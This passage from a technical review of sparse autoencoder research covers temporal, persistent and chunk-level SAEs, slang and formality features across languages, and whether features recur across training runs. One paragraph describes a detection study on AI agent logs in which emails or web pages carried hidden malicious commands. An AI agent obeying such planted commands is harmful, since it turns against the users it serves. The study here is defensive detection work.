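The choice of training pairs also affects what the features pick up. In one variant, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from up to 25 tokens earlier instead of the one just before. Probe accuracy then rose by 0.11 for identifying the question, fell by 0.10 for part of speech, and hardly changed for subject. Pairing tokens from opposite ends of a long document might make the features reflect genre more, but they would also reflect the document's topic more.

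### Persistent SAEs: a decay rate for each feature

Bhalla and colleagues decided in advance how many features should last. Luo and colleagues let training decide this for each feature separately. Their SAE first computes an ordinary sparse activation $a_t$ for each feature, then mixes it into a running state $h_t$:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)a_t$$

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from these states, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}}h_t - b \rVert^2$, plus a small term that revives unused features. Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999, which is trained with the other parameters. If keeping a feature's past activity helps reconstruct activations at later tokens, training raises its $\lambda$.

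The table shows the state over ten tokens, starting from zero, for a feature whose activation is 1 when it fires.

| | Token 1 | Token 5 | Token 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.5$, fires on token 1 only | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$, fires on token 1 only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, fires on every token | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$, fires on every token | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.096 |

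With $\lambda = 0.5$, the state follows the current token closely. With $\lambda = 0.99$, it needs 69 tokens of constant firing to reach half its full value, and it also fades slowly. If the feature fires on every tenth token, the slow state settles at about 0.1, while the fast one keeps jumping to about 0.5 and dropping almost to zero. A slow state could therefore mark a whole patent even if the feature fires only on scattered words.

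With this design, about 22 features receive a new activation on each token, but around 500 have a non-zero state, so a context signal can persist without using one of the new activations each time. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to the 20 largest states, the variance explained on Gemma-2-2B fell from 72.5% to 68.9%, below the 71.7% explained by a standard SAE with the same limit.

Most features decayed quickly. In Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below about 0.44. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.34 in Pythia-12B. The slowest example that Luo and colleagues describe, a cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B, has a $\lambda$ of 0.92. Even at that rate, half of the state is gone after about eight tokens, so a feature has to keep firing to stay active through a document.

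These slow features also fire intermittently. Luo and colleagues joined sentences on four exam subjects and compared the slowest 1% of features between pairs of tokens. The features' states, which are running averages of their activations, were much more similar within a subject than between subjects, with a difference of 0.57 in average similarity. For the activations themselves, the difference was only 0.03. So the context is visible only in the running averages, and most of these features are not context features.

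That average tracks the subject well. In longer sequences that switched between MMLU subjects, a probe on the slowest 1% of Gemma's features identified the current subject with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for the full dictionary. The learned $\lambda$ can thus be used to find, without labels, a small set of features that carry the topic.

A simpler method was more accurate when the probe could use every feature. Luo and colleagues applied the same running average to all the features of a standard SAE, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.9, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91. The averages explained at most 33% of the variance in activations, too little to be useful for reconstruction, but a classifier does not need to reconstruct activations. Averaging ordinary features may be enough for researchers who only want to detect a known kind of text.

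Luo and colleagues ran the closest test of whether slow features preserve a signal from a single line, such as the opening of a contract. They used logs of AI agents in which an email or web page sometimes contained a hidden malicious command. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage, then applied them up to 350 tokens later. They included only failed attacks, so the probes could not rely on the agent's harmful actions. Fast features detected the command well at first but fell towards chance later, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

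Luo and colleagues suggest that this signal comes partly from the stored state and partly from the same features firing again. Repeated firing probably contributes more, because with a $\lambda$ of 0.92, less than 0.1% of a state remains after 100 tokens. The language model itself must then carry most of the information forward, and the slow features make it easier to read.

### Chunk-level SAEs: encoding a span of text

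A more radical remedy is to stop encoding single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and gave the SAE one vector per chunk, the average $\mu$ of its token activations. Their Mean-Chunk SAE encodes this average and rebuilds it, with the loss

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the chunk and $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output. Averaging reverses the disadvantage of a context signal. In the earlier example, the contract vector had a length of 1 and the word vector a length of 3. If the contract vector is present on all 256 tokens of a chunk, its length in the average is still 1. A word vector present on only one of them shrinks to about 0.01. Common words and repeated formatting survive the averaging too, so the features are not necessarily abstract.

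The Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk $B$ instead, and vice versa:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_B) \rVert^2\right)$$

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so no information can leak between them through attention. Only what the chunks have in common helps the prediction. Unlike the contrastive loss in Temporal SAEs, this loss does not penalise similarity between two patents, so it should suit genre better. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks. All the losses include a small term to revive unused features.

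Wang and colleagues trained a Mean-Chunk SAE, a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same billion tokens of The Pile. Each had 65,536 features and read activations from Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers then picked 1,000 random features from each SAE and, for each feature, showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if one meaning or function explained at least six of the texts and no surface pattern was enough to explain them. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for the Mean-Chunk SAE, 17.2% for the standard SAE and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE.

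The 34.8% is not a count of genre features, and the test may exclude some of them. The test's instructions classify boilerplate, markup and fixed phrases as surface patterns. A feature that recognised software licences by their standard wording would therefore fail the test, although standard wording is one of the conventions that define the genre.

In a retrieval test, Wang and colleagues took a passage and searched for another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages shared very few words. Cross-Chunk features ranked the right candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level methods.

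Passages from the same document share a genre as well as a topic, but genre alone could not produce scores this high. If a tenth of the candidates shared the query's genre and the features revealed nothing else, the right passage would be in the top five only about 7% of the time. The features must carry more specific information, most likely about the topic.

Cross-Chunk features also did best at sorting research papers into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years. Because all the texts are research papers, this task tests for topic rather than genre.

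Wang and colleagues controlled for wording in one of their experiments, and a similar design could work for register. They had a language model write passages containing a type of reasoning, such as backtracking from a failed plan. The model then rewrote the passages without telltale words such as "wait", keeping the broad topic and the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while features from the token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features. But it shows that a chunk-level feature can respond to how a passage proceeds and not only to its vocabulary.

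### Separating predictable from new information

Lubana and colleagues keep one code per token but divide it in two. An attention module looks at earlier tokens and produces the predictable part $z_p$. A sparse code $z_n$ then represents what is new at the current token. With a shared dictionary $D$, the loss is

$$L = \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_{n,t})$$

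where $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight, not a decay rate. The penalty applies only to the new part, so a context signal that earlier tokens already reveal does not compete with word-level features for a place.

They tested this on Gemma-2-2B by separating slow changes in its activations from fast ones. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes and 0.18 to the fast ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so they capture some of the slow changes but more of the fast ones.

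In stories, however, the predictable part changed from one event to the next, while the genre stayed the same. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself. Much of it may be a component that nearly all text shares, which would not help distinguish a contract from a forum post.

The attention module in Luo and colleagues' version also added about 1.07 billion parameters, while a Persistent SAE adds one number per feature. Their version explained 62% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73% for a standard SAE. Lubana and colleagues, who trained on twice as many tokens, had found that the method and a standard SAE explained about the same amount of variance.

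### From topic to genre and register

The clearest result from these studies about the kind of text comes from Lubana and colleagues' analysis of 1,000 conversations between a user and an AI assistant. When they plotted the codes for each token in two dimensions, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's text from the assistant's. Users and assistants write in different registers, so the predictable part may represent register. But most of the excerpts contained a single exchange, with the user first and the assistant second, so the separation could instead reflect position in the conversation or the markers that show whose turn it is.

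Lubana and colleagues also found a feature for slang, but in the part of the code that represents new information. This makes sense if the feature responds to individual slang words, which are hard to predict from context. The predictable part could still contain a signal for casual register in general, but they did not look for one there.

In Luo and colleagues' examples, the features that point to a genre or source are fast. They include features for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No.", software licence terms and SQL commands that create tables, all with a $\lambda$ of 0.05 or less. The slow features are mostly about subjects, such as cosmology, muscle cars or alpine ecology. The slow feature closest to a register is one for self-acceptance in stories of personal growth. Luo and colleagues chose these examples from features that were easy to describe, so the dictionary may contain slow genre features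 that they do not mention. Still, the pattern fits Biber and Conrad's account of genre markers, since a feature that detects a one-off marker has nothing to detect in the rest of the document.

Some Temporal SAE features have labels that suggest genres, including "patent descriptions", "medical case reports" and "court case citations". If the features are numbered in the order that Bhalla and colleagues describe, the high-level group contains all three, along with a feature labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", which clearly responds to spelling. A standard SAE on the same model also had features for patents and court cases, so those features do not depend on the Temporal SAE's training method.

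Another feature, labeled "legal and formal language", shows why such features need testing. Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset in which people had marked one reply as better. The feature was more active in the rejected replies, but the researchers concluded that this link with people's preferences was spurious, because the rejected replies were also longer (averaging 49 tokens against 38) and the feature's activity rose with the difference in length. A feature for "informal personal anecdotes" was also more active in the rejected replies, which is another reason to doubt that people were rejecting formal language. One of the replies that most activated the "legal and formal" feature, compared with its alternative, was a chatty answer about immigration that quoted a magazine article.

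## Informal register across languages

The word "fire" is literal in "there was a big fire in London" but slang for something excellent in "That movie was straight fire". A feature that only detects the word would be equally active in both sentences. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used words like this to look for features that respond to informal register and to test whether English, Hebrew and Russian share them.

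### Words with a literal and a slang sense

Native speakers first listed words that have both kinds of meaning. Kialy and colleagues then collected human-written sentences containing those words from sources such as subtitles, forums, song lyrics and social media.

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target words | 130 | 18 | 15 |
| Slang uses | 968 | 1,776 | 538 |
| Literal uses | 1,857 | 2,751 | 721 |
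| Share of slang uses from the five commonest words | 23% | 79% | 58% |

Some sentences came with labels, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 96% of its English slang labels and 92% of its Hebrew ones were correct.

The researchers ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They read its residual stream at layers 9 and 20 with public SAEs of 131,072 features each, looking only at the tokens of the target word. For each feature $i$ and each language, they calculated

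$$\Delta_i = P(\text{active} \mid \text{slang}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{literal})$$

Feature 93521 at layer 20, for example, is active on 43.0% of Russian slang tokens and 1.0% of literal ones, so its $\Delta$ for Russian is 0.42.

This score only partly controls for vocabulary, because it pools all the words in a language. Suppose one word is slang in 90 of its 100 uses and another in 10 of its 100. A feature that fires on every use of the first word and never on the second has a $\Delta$ of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though it doesn't distinguish slang from other uses of either word. Calculating $\Delta$ for each word separately and then averaging would give the feature a score of zero.

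Most of the literal sentences came from the same collections as the slang ones, so the two sets share much of their register as well as their source. One of the literal examples, "I think I better go home before I'm sick", is also casual speech. A feature that stayed active throughout casual conversation would fire on both kinds of sentence and have a $\Delta$ near zero. The method therefore finds features for slang senses of words, but could easily miss a context feature for casual register.

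### The shared features

Kialy and colleagues ranked the features by $\Delta$ and compared the top 100 for each language. At layer 9, nine features were on all three lists, 32 were on exactly two and 209 were on only one. At layer 20 the numbers were 10, 30 and 210. Most of the features that distinguish slang from literal uses are therefore specific to one language, at least by this cut-off.

To estimate how many features would appear on all three lists by chance, Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and rebuilt the lists each time. On average, 0.74 features were on all three lists, and the maximum was seven. If the lists were random draws from the whole dictionary, the expected number would be $100^3 / 131{,}072^2$, or about 0.00006. That figure underestimates chance overlap because many features never fire on the target words, and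 frequently active ones are more likely to reach a list by chance.

So the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But shuffling the labels also breaks their link to everything else that differs between slang and literal uses, including meaning. The words for "fire" can mean "excellent" in all three languages, so a feature for strong approval could be on all three lists.

No shared feature detects slang well by itself. The table shows how often the two shared features with the highest average $\Delta$ at layer 20 are active on slang and on literal tokens.

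| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 35440, slang / literal | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| Feature 93521, slang / literal | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

Across the three languages, feature 93521 has a precision of 96.6%, a recall of 24.0% and an F1 of 0.384. It was the only feature at layer 20 to rank in the top ten on all three measures. Its precision would be lower in ordinary text, since slang made up 41% of the tokens in this test. Other features caught more than 85% of slang tokens but with much lower precision. Some of the missing recall may come from counting tokens rather than words. Gemma splits the Hebrew and Russian words into nearly two tokens on average, so a feature that fires once per word would miss almost half the tokens.

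Kialy and colleagues multiplied each shared feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which words the feature promotes. Feature 35440 raises the logits of "dudes", "funky" and "homie", and feature 93521 raises those of "vibes", "swag" and "awesome". About half of the shared features gave lists like these, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The promoted words are mostly English, even for some features that do not separate slang from literal uses in English. One of these, which was only on the Russian list, promotes "amazing", "fantastic" and "good", which express approval but aren't slang.

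Automatic labels can be just as ambiguous. Neuronpedia gives two labels for a feature in the larger Gemma-3-27B-IT. One is "vibe", and the other describes upbeat slang in an informal, promotional style.

The shared features' decoder directions are also more alike in the deeper layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.152 at layer 20. Kialy and colleagues divided these figures by the average absolute similarity between shared and random features, which gave ratios of 4.3 and 7.8. The directions are still far from parallel, since a cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. Random features are a weak comparison, because ten features about cooking would probably be more alike than ten random ones. Comparing the shared features with ten slang features from a single language would show whether being shared makes any difference.

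### Steering formality in nine languages

To test whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged their decoder directions and scaled the result to length 1. They added this vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at every generated token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the text less formal and a negative one more formal. The researchers had the model complete 20 sentence openings, such as "The exam results were", at six strengths from −150 to 100. They did this in the three original languages and in six they had not used to find the features (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic). GPT-4o-mini then rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

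Formality fell in every language as the steering strength $\alpha$ rose. With the layer 20 features, the correlation between $\alpha$ and formality was between −0.40 and −0.51 in the original languages, and ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese in the six new ones. Average formality in the new languages dropped from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, with most of the change on the informal side. Steering strength explains only 11% to 26% of the variance in the ratings, though some of the rest must come from differences between prompts and errors by the judge.

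As a control, the researchers built vectors from five sets of ten random features and tested them in English and German at strengths of −150, 0 and 150. The average correlations were 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared features at the same strengths. Adding a vector of this size in an arbitrary direction evidently does not change formality much.

This control doesn't support their further claim that the judge does not mistake broken text for informal text, because the random vectors left the completions coherent, so the judge saw no broken text. That mistake is less likely to affect the main results, which use strengths of at most 100. The perplexity of the completions stayed low and stable up to that strength and rose sharply beyond it.

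These features may be effective for reasons other than being shared by all three languages. In another test, the researchers steered each original language with features from the top 20 of both other languages, leaving out any in its own top 20. At layer 20 the correlations were −0.72 to −0.77, stronger than those for the ten shared features. Some of the ten could be in these sets, because a feature can be in a language's top 100 without being in its top 20. Steering with the nine shared features at layer 9 also worked better than with the ten at layer 20, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.64, although the directions of the layer 9 features were less alike.

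### Slang, approval and informality

Because every feature in the study comes from slang words, the steering results are the main evidence that the features relate to informal register more broadly. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses of a word can also differ in meaning, topic and emotion. They describe the features as strongly associated with informal register but do not claim to have separated register from content.

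When the researchers steered completions of "In my opinion, the movie was" toward informality, the English result was "so good", and the Russian ones used words for "awesome" and "a blast". The model was not translating fixed English slang, but all of these completions are enthusiastic, so the vector might increase enthusiasm, which people often express informally. Approval can't be the whole explanation, because the most common slang words in the dataset include a Hebrew word for "messed up" and the Russian for "trash". A direct test would be to steer completions that criticise something and check whether they become casual while staying critical. Counting contractions, pronouns and the other forms in Biber's first dimension would also help, because they are common in informal English whether or not it contains slang.

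The formality ratings are least certain in the languages that matter most for the claim. On 120 completions that people had also rated, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 overall, 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same texts correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. Nobody checked the judge in the other five languages. Random errors would weaken the measured effect of steering, so they cannot explain it, but a consistent error could, for example if the judge rated any enthusiastic text as informal.

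About 10% of the steered completions switched language, nearly always to English and more often when the model was steered toward informality. Kialy and colleagues therefore suggest that the features may work partly as an English-centred hub. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports a similar asymmetry for topic.

That 2025 paper reports that topic vectors built from English text generally steered a model's output better than vectors built from text in the output language. If the model represented topics the same way in every language, both kinds should have worked about equally well.

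### Other formality directions and style neurons

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, steered formality using the difference between a model's average activations on formal and informal texts, rather than starting from slang words. They computed this difference from English data only and added it at every layer while the model answered questions in nine languages. They scored the results out of 100, combining a model judge's rating of register with a rating of relevance.

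On Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering toward informality scored 76.8, which supports the finding that one direction can make this model less formal in several languages. But that was the highest score among nine models, which averaged 48.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.5 and Aya-Expanse-8B scored 0, so Kialy and colleagues may have picked a model that is unusually easy to steer this way. Steering toward formality averaged 98.2, but this is weaker evidence that steering works, because chat models probably answer such questions fairly formally anyway.

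Other properties of language also have shared representations across languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested directions for figurative language on four models and six languages and found that they shared effective components. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that ablating only the multilingual grammar features reduced a classifier to near chance across languages. Kialy and colleagues did not ablate their shared features, so it is unknown whether the model needs them to recognise or produce slang.

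Earlier work on neurons suggests that removing a few units might change little. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) looked for neurons in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 that were strongly active on one style of English text but not on its opposite. They excluded neurons shared by both styles because an existing method for finding language neurons had selected mostly the same ones for each, with an overlap of nearly 95% for Democratic and Republican text.

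They then asked the model to rewrite formal sentences informally. Setting the "formal" neurons to zero raised the share of successful rewrites only from 11.2% to 13.6% and made the output less fluent, with perplexity rising from 88 to 97. Setting the "informal" neurons to zero lowered the success rate to 8.5%. Both changes in success rate are in the expected direction, but they are small.

Japanese speakers choose different verb forms depending on whom they are addressing, so politeness in Japanese can be used to study register through grammar. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Japanese model 56 pairs of scenarios that called for different levels of politeness. A linear probe told the two kinds of scenario apart with 96% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind), and the model changed its preferred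 continuation to suit the scenario in 93% of pairs. The probe detects which register a situation requires before the model has written anything in that register.

Braun's test of indirect refusals shows that a probe score can mislead without a check on the model's behaviour. The probe scored 95%, but the model's preference changed in only 43% of pairs once Braun corrected for the length of the continuations. He attributes the mismatch to his examples, in which politeness and length varied together.

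## Whether the features survive a new seed or a larger dictionary

Slang feature 93521 comes from a single public dictionary. Kialy and colleagues used one dictionary for each layer, so their results cannot show whether another training run would have produced the same feature. An SAE starts from random numbers, which depend on a seed, and its features end up in no particular order, so entry 93521 of a retrained dictionary would probably respond to something unrelated. The other dictionaries in the same public collection are little help because Google DeepMind started all of them from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

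### Matching two dictionaries

To decide whether a feature has reappeared, researchers usually compare decoder directions. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one dictionary and $d'_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ in another, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features count as a match if their similarity reaches a threshold, most often 0.7. Chance would seldom produce such a value. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) calculate that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. But a match at 0.7 can be loose, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two features.

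Researchers also have to decide whether two features in one dictionary may match the same feature in the other. Suppose dictionary A has a feature for contracts and a feature for software licences, with these similarities to two features in dictionary B (all invented):

| | B: legal text | B: numbered lists |
|---|---|---|
| A: contracts | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A: software licences | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Many-to-one matching allows both of A's features to match "legal text", so both survive at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, 1.20, which matches contracts with legal text and licences with numbered lists. Only the contracts feature then passes the 0.7 threshold. Under either rule, one feature survives at a threshold of 0.8 and none survives at 0.95.

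The best threshold may differ between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used exploratory analysis to choose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. These were meant to separate features with new information from features that a smaller dictionary already covers.

A decoder direction shows what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, but not when the feature fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead compares features by the normalised average product of their activations on the same text. The two approaches often give similar results. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder similarity predicted activation similarity well for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$). The results can still differ for an individual feature, and can differ greatly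 for broad features, as an example below shows.

### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values. The researchers matched the features one-to-one, first by encoder vectors and then by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

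As Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with more seeds on the Pythia layer, the share of one dictionary's features with no counterpart in any of the others fell slowly. It was still about 35% with nine SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

A feature with no close match in a second run can still have a good label. Paulo and Belrose show five matched pairs, three of which fall below the similarity threshold. In all three, the first run's feature concerns legal text. One responds to "the" and other common words in formal legal language such as disclaimers, licences and court documents. A language model that used this feature's label to detect when it was active scored 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the second run had a similarity of only 0.27 and seemed to respond to punctuation and short connecting words. The other two first-run features respond to abbreviations in legal citations.

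Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because the first feature had a good label and its partner had a bad one, so they can't be used to estimate how often legal features disappear. But they show that an accurately labelled legal feature can be absent from another run. All three features respond to particular words in legal text, and none was shown to mark a whole document as legal.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they counted the other dictionaries that contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

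$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average reappearance rate $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, but individual features varied widely. About 52% were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. A few extra runs are enough to tell the two groups apart. A feature with a 95% reappearance rate has an 86% chance of recurring in all three of three new runs, while a feature with a 5% rate has a 1 in 8,000 chance.

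### Why the two results differ

An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that another run contained a match for 75% of a dictionary's features on average. It is therefore the same kind of number as Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but almost everything behind it is different:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP layer | Residual stream |
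| Dictionary size | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
| Share of features matched | 30% | About 75% |

The pairing rule explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing, the set of matched features stayed nearly the same. Paulo and Belrose also got almost the same share of matched features with a many-to-one rule.

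The share of features that match across seeds could depend heavily on whether the encoder vectors must match too. Jedryszek and Crook compared SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features. Fewer than 10% of features had a match by decoder direction alone, and fewer than 2% did under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also requires the encoder vectors to match.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for the same model shared a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features. The stable share fell from 56% to 48% in Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, and the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M at layer 7, but the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in GPT-2 at layer 4. A survival rate for SAE features measured in one model and layer is therefore a poor guide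 to the rate in another.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK SAEs. The older design mostly reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% to 86% of the variance, while TopK SAEs explained 86% to 90%.

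Training on more data makes features more stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then settled at around 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can reconstruct activations well after relatively little data, but needs much more to learn reproducible features. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a dictionary's features would reappear if it were retrained.

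Jedryszek and Crook made their dictionaries more reproducible by penalising large weights during training. Among the features that stayed in use, the share with a match rose to about 50% by decoder direction and 35% by the stricter rule. But the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 features at the sparsity level they studied most closely. About 600 of these matched by the stricter rule, compared with at most 330 or so without the penalty. The number of matched features therefore came closer to doubling, even though their share rose more than tenfold.

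The number of seeds limits how precise any of these figures can be, and testing on more text does not make up for having only a few seeds. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, five SAEs trained on a very small model gave a standard error of 0.0038 from the choice of seeds, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of test documents.

### What the stable and unstable features respond to

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the unstable features were mostly about spelling and other surface patterns. Typical labels were "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy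 on a balanced set of 100.

Some stable features are close to markers of register. One responds to references to earlier text, such as "as described above", and another to descriptions of characters in stories or films. But Gerasimov and colleagues list no example label that describes a whole kind of text.

One test compared how much the two groups matter by removing either random stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the SAE's reconstruction, then feeding the result back into GPT-2. More unstable features were removed because they fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the stable features raised the model's prediction error much more, even though four unstable features together fire more often than one stable feature (0.72% against 0.44%). The features that fail to reappear after retraining therefore mostly contribute little to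 prediction individually.

The directions of the unstable features also lay mostly in a part of the activation space that was much the same in every run and had fewer effective dimensions than the stable features needed. Different runs can yield different directions that span this same part, just as two people can describe every location on a map using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The researchers point out that this is one way instability can arise, and that real unstable features may have other causes.

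Retraining can also expose features that have a convincing label but reflect nothing the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels score well even for features from models with random parameters. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, many labels again scored well, but the share of features that were stable across retraining fell sharply.

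### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

A feature that every seed produces in a small dictionary can still disappear in a larger one, replaced by several narrower features. Leask and colleagues recount an example of this feature splitting from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Each narrower feature may be accurate, but a researcher who uses only one of them to detect base64 will miss the text that the other two cover.

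The same thing happened with mathematical text, which is closer to a genre. Smaller dictionaries for that model had general features for it, while larger ones had features for more specific kinds of mathematics. Mathematical text has a distinctive register as well as a subject, and the narrower features divided it by subject.

In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing in some places where it should. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a general feature for words that start with L doesn't fire on "lion" because a more specific feature does.

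One feature can represent two things at once, as with "party" in contracts. If the decoder direction of a "lion" feature includes the direction for the initial letter, the L feature stays off on "lion" but still fires on other words that start with L. A contract feature could similarly fail to fire on words such as "indemnify" that have their own features, even though these are the words where a reader would most expect it to fire.

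Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide existing features more finely. Using a method they call stitching, they added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones, with sizes ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. A feature carried new information if adding it improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was then counted twice.

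Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features produced 657 features with no close match in the smaller dictionary. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3. A small dictionary can therefore miss a property for lack of room, even if the language model represents it clearly.

They also found single features in larger dictionaries that resembled several features in a smaller one. In their illustration, a small dictionary describes coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, so a blue square needs two active features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information.

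A larger dictionary could similarly replace separate topic and format features with features for their combinations. WebOrganizer has 24 topics and 24 formats, so a dictionary needs 48 features to represent each one separately, with two active on a page. If the dictionary has room for all 576 combinations, one active feature per page is enough, but no single feature then represents legal notices across all topics. How far this happens in practice depends on how many combinations are common enough to be worth a feature.

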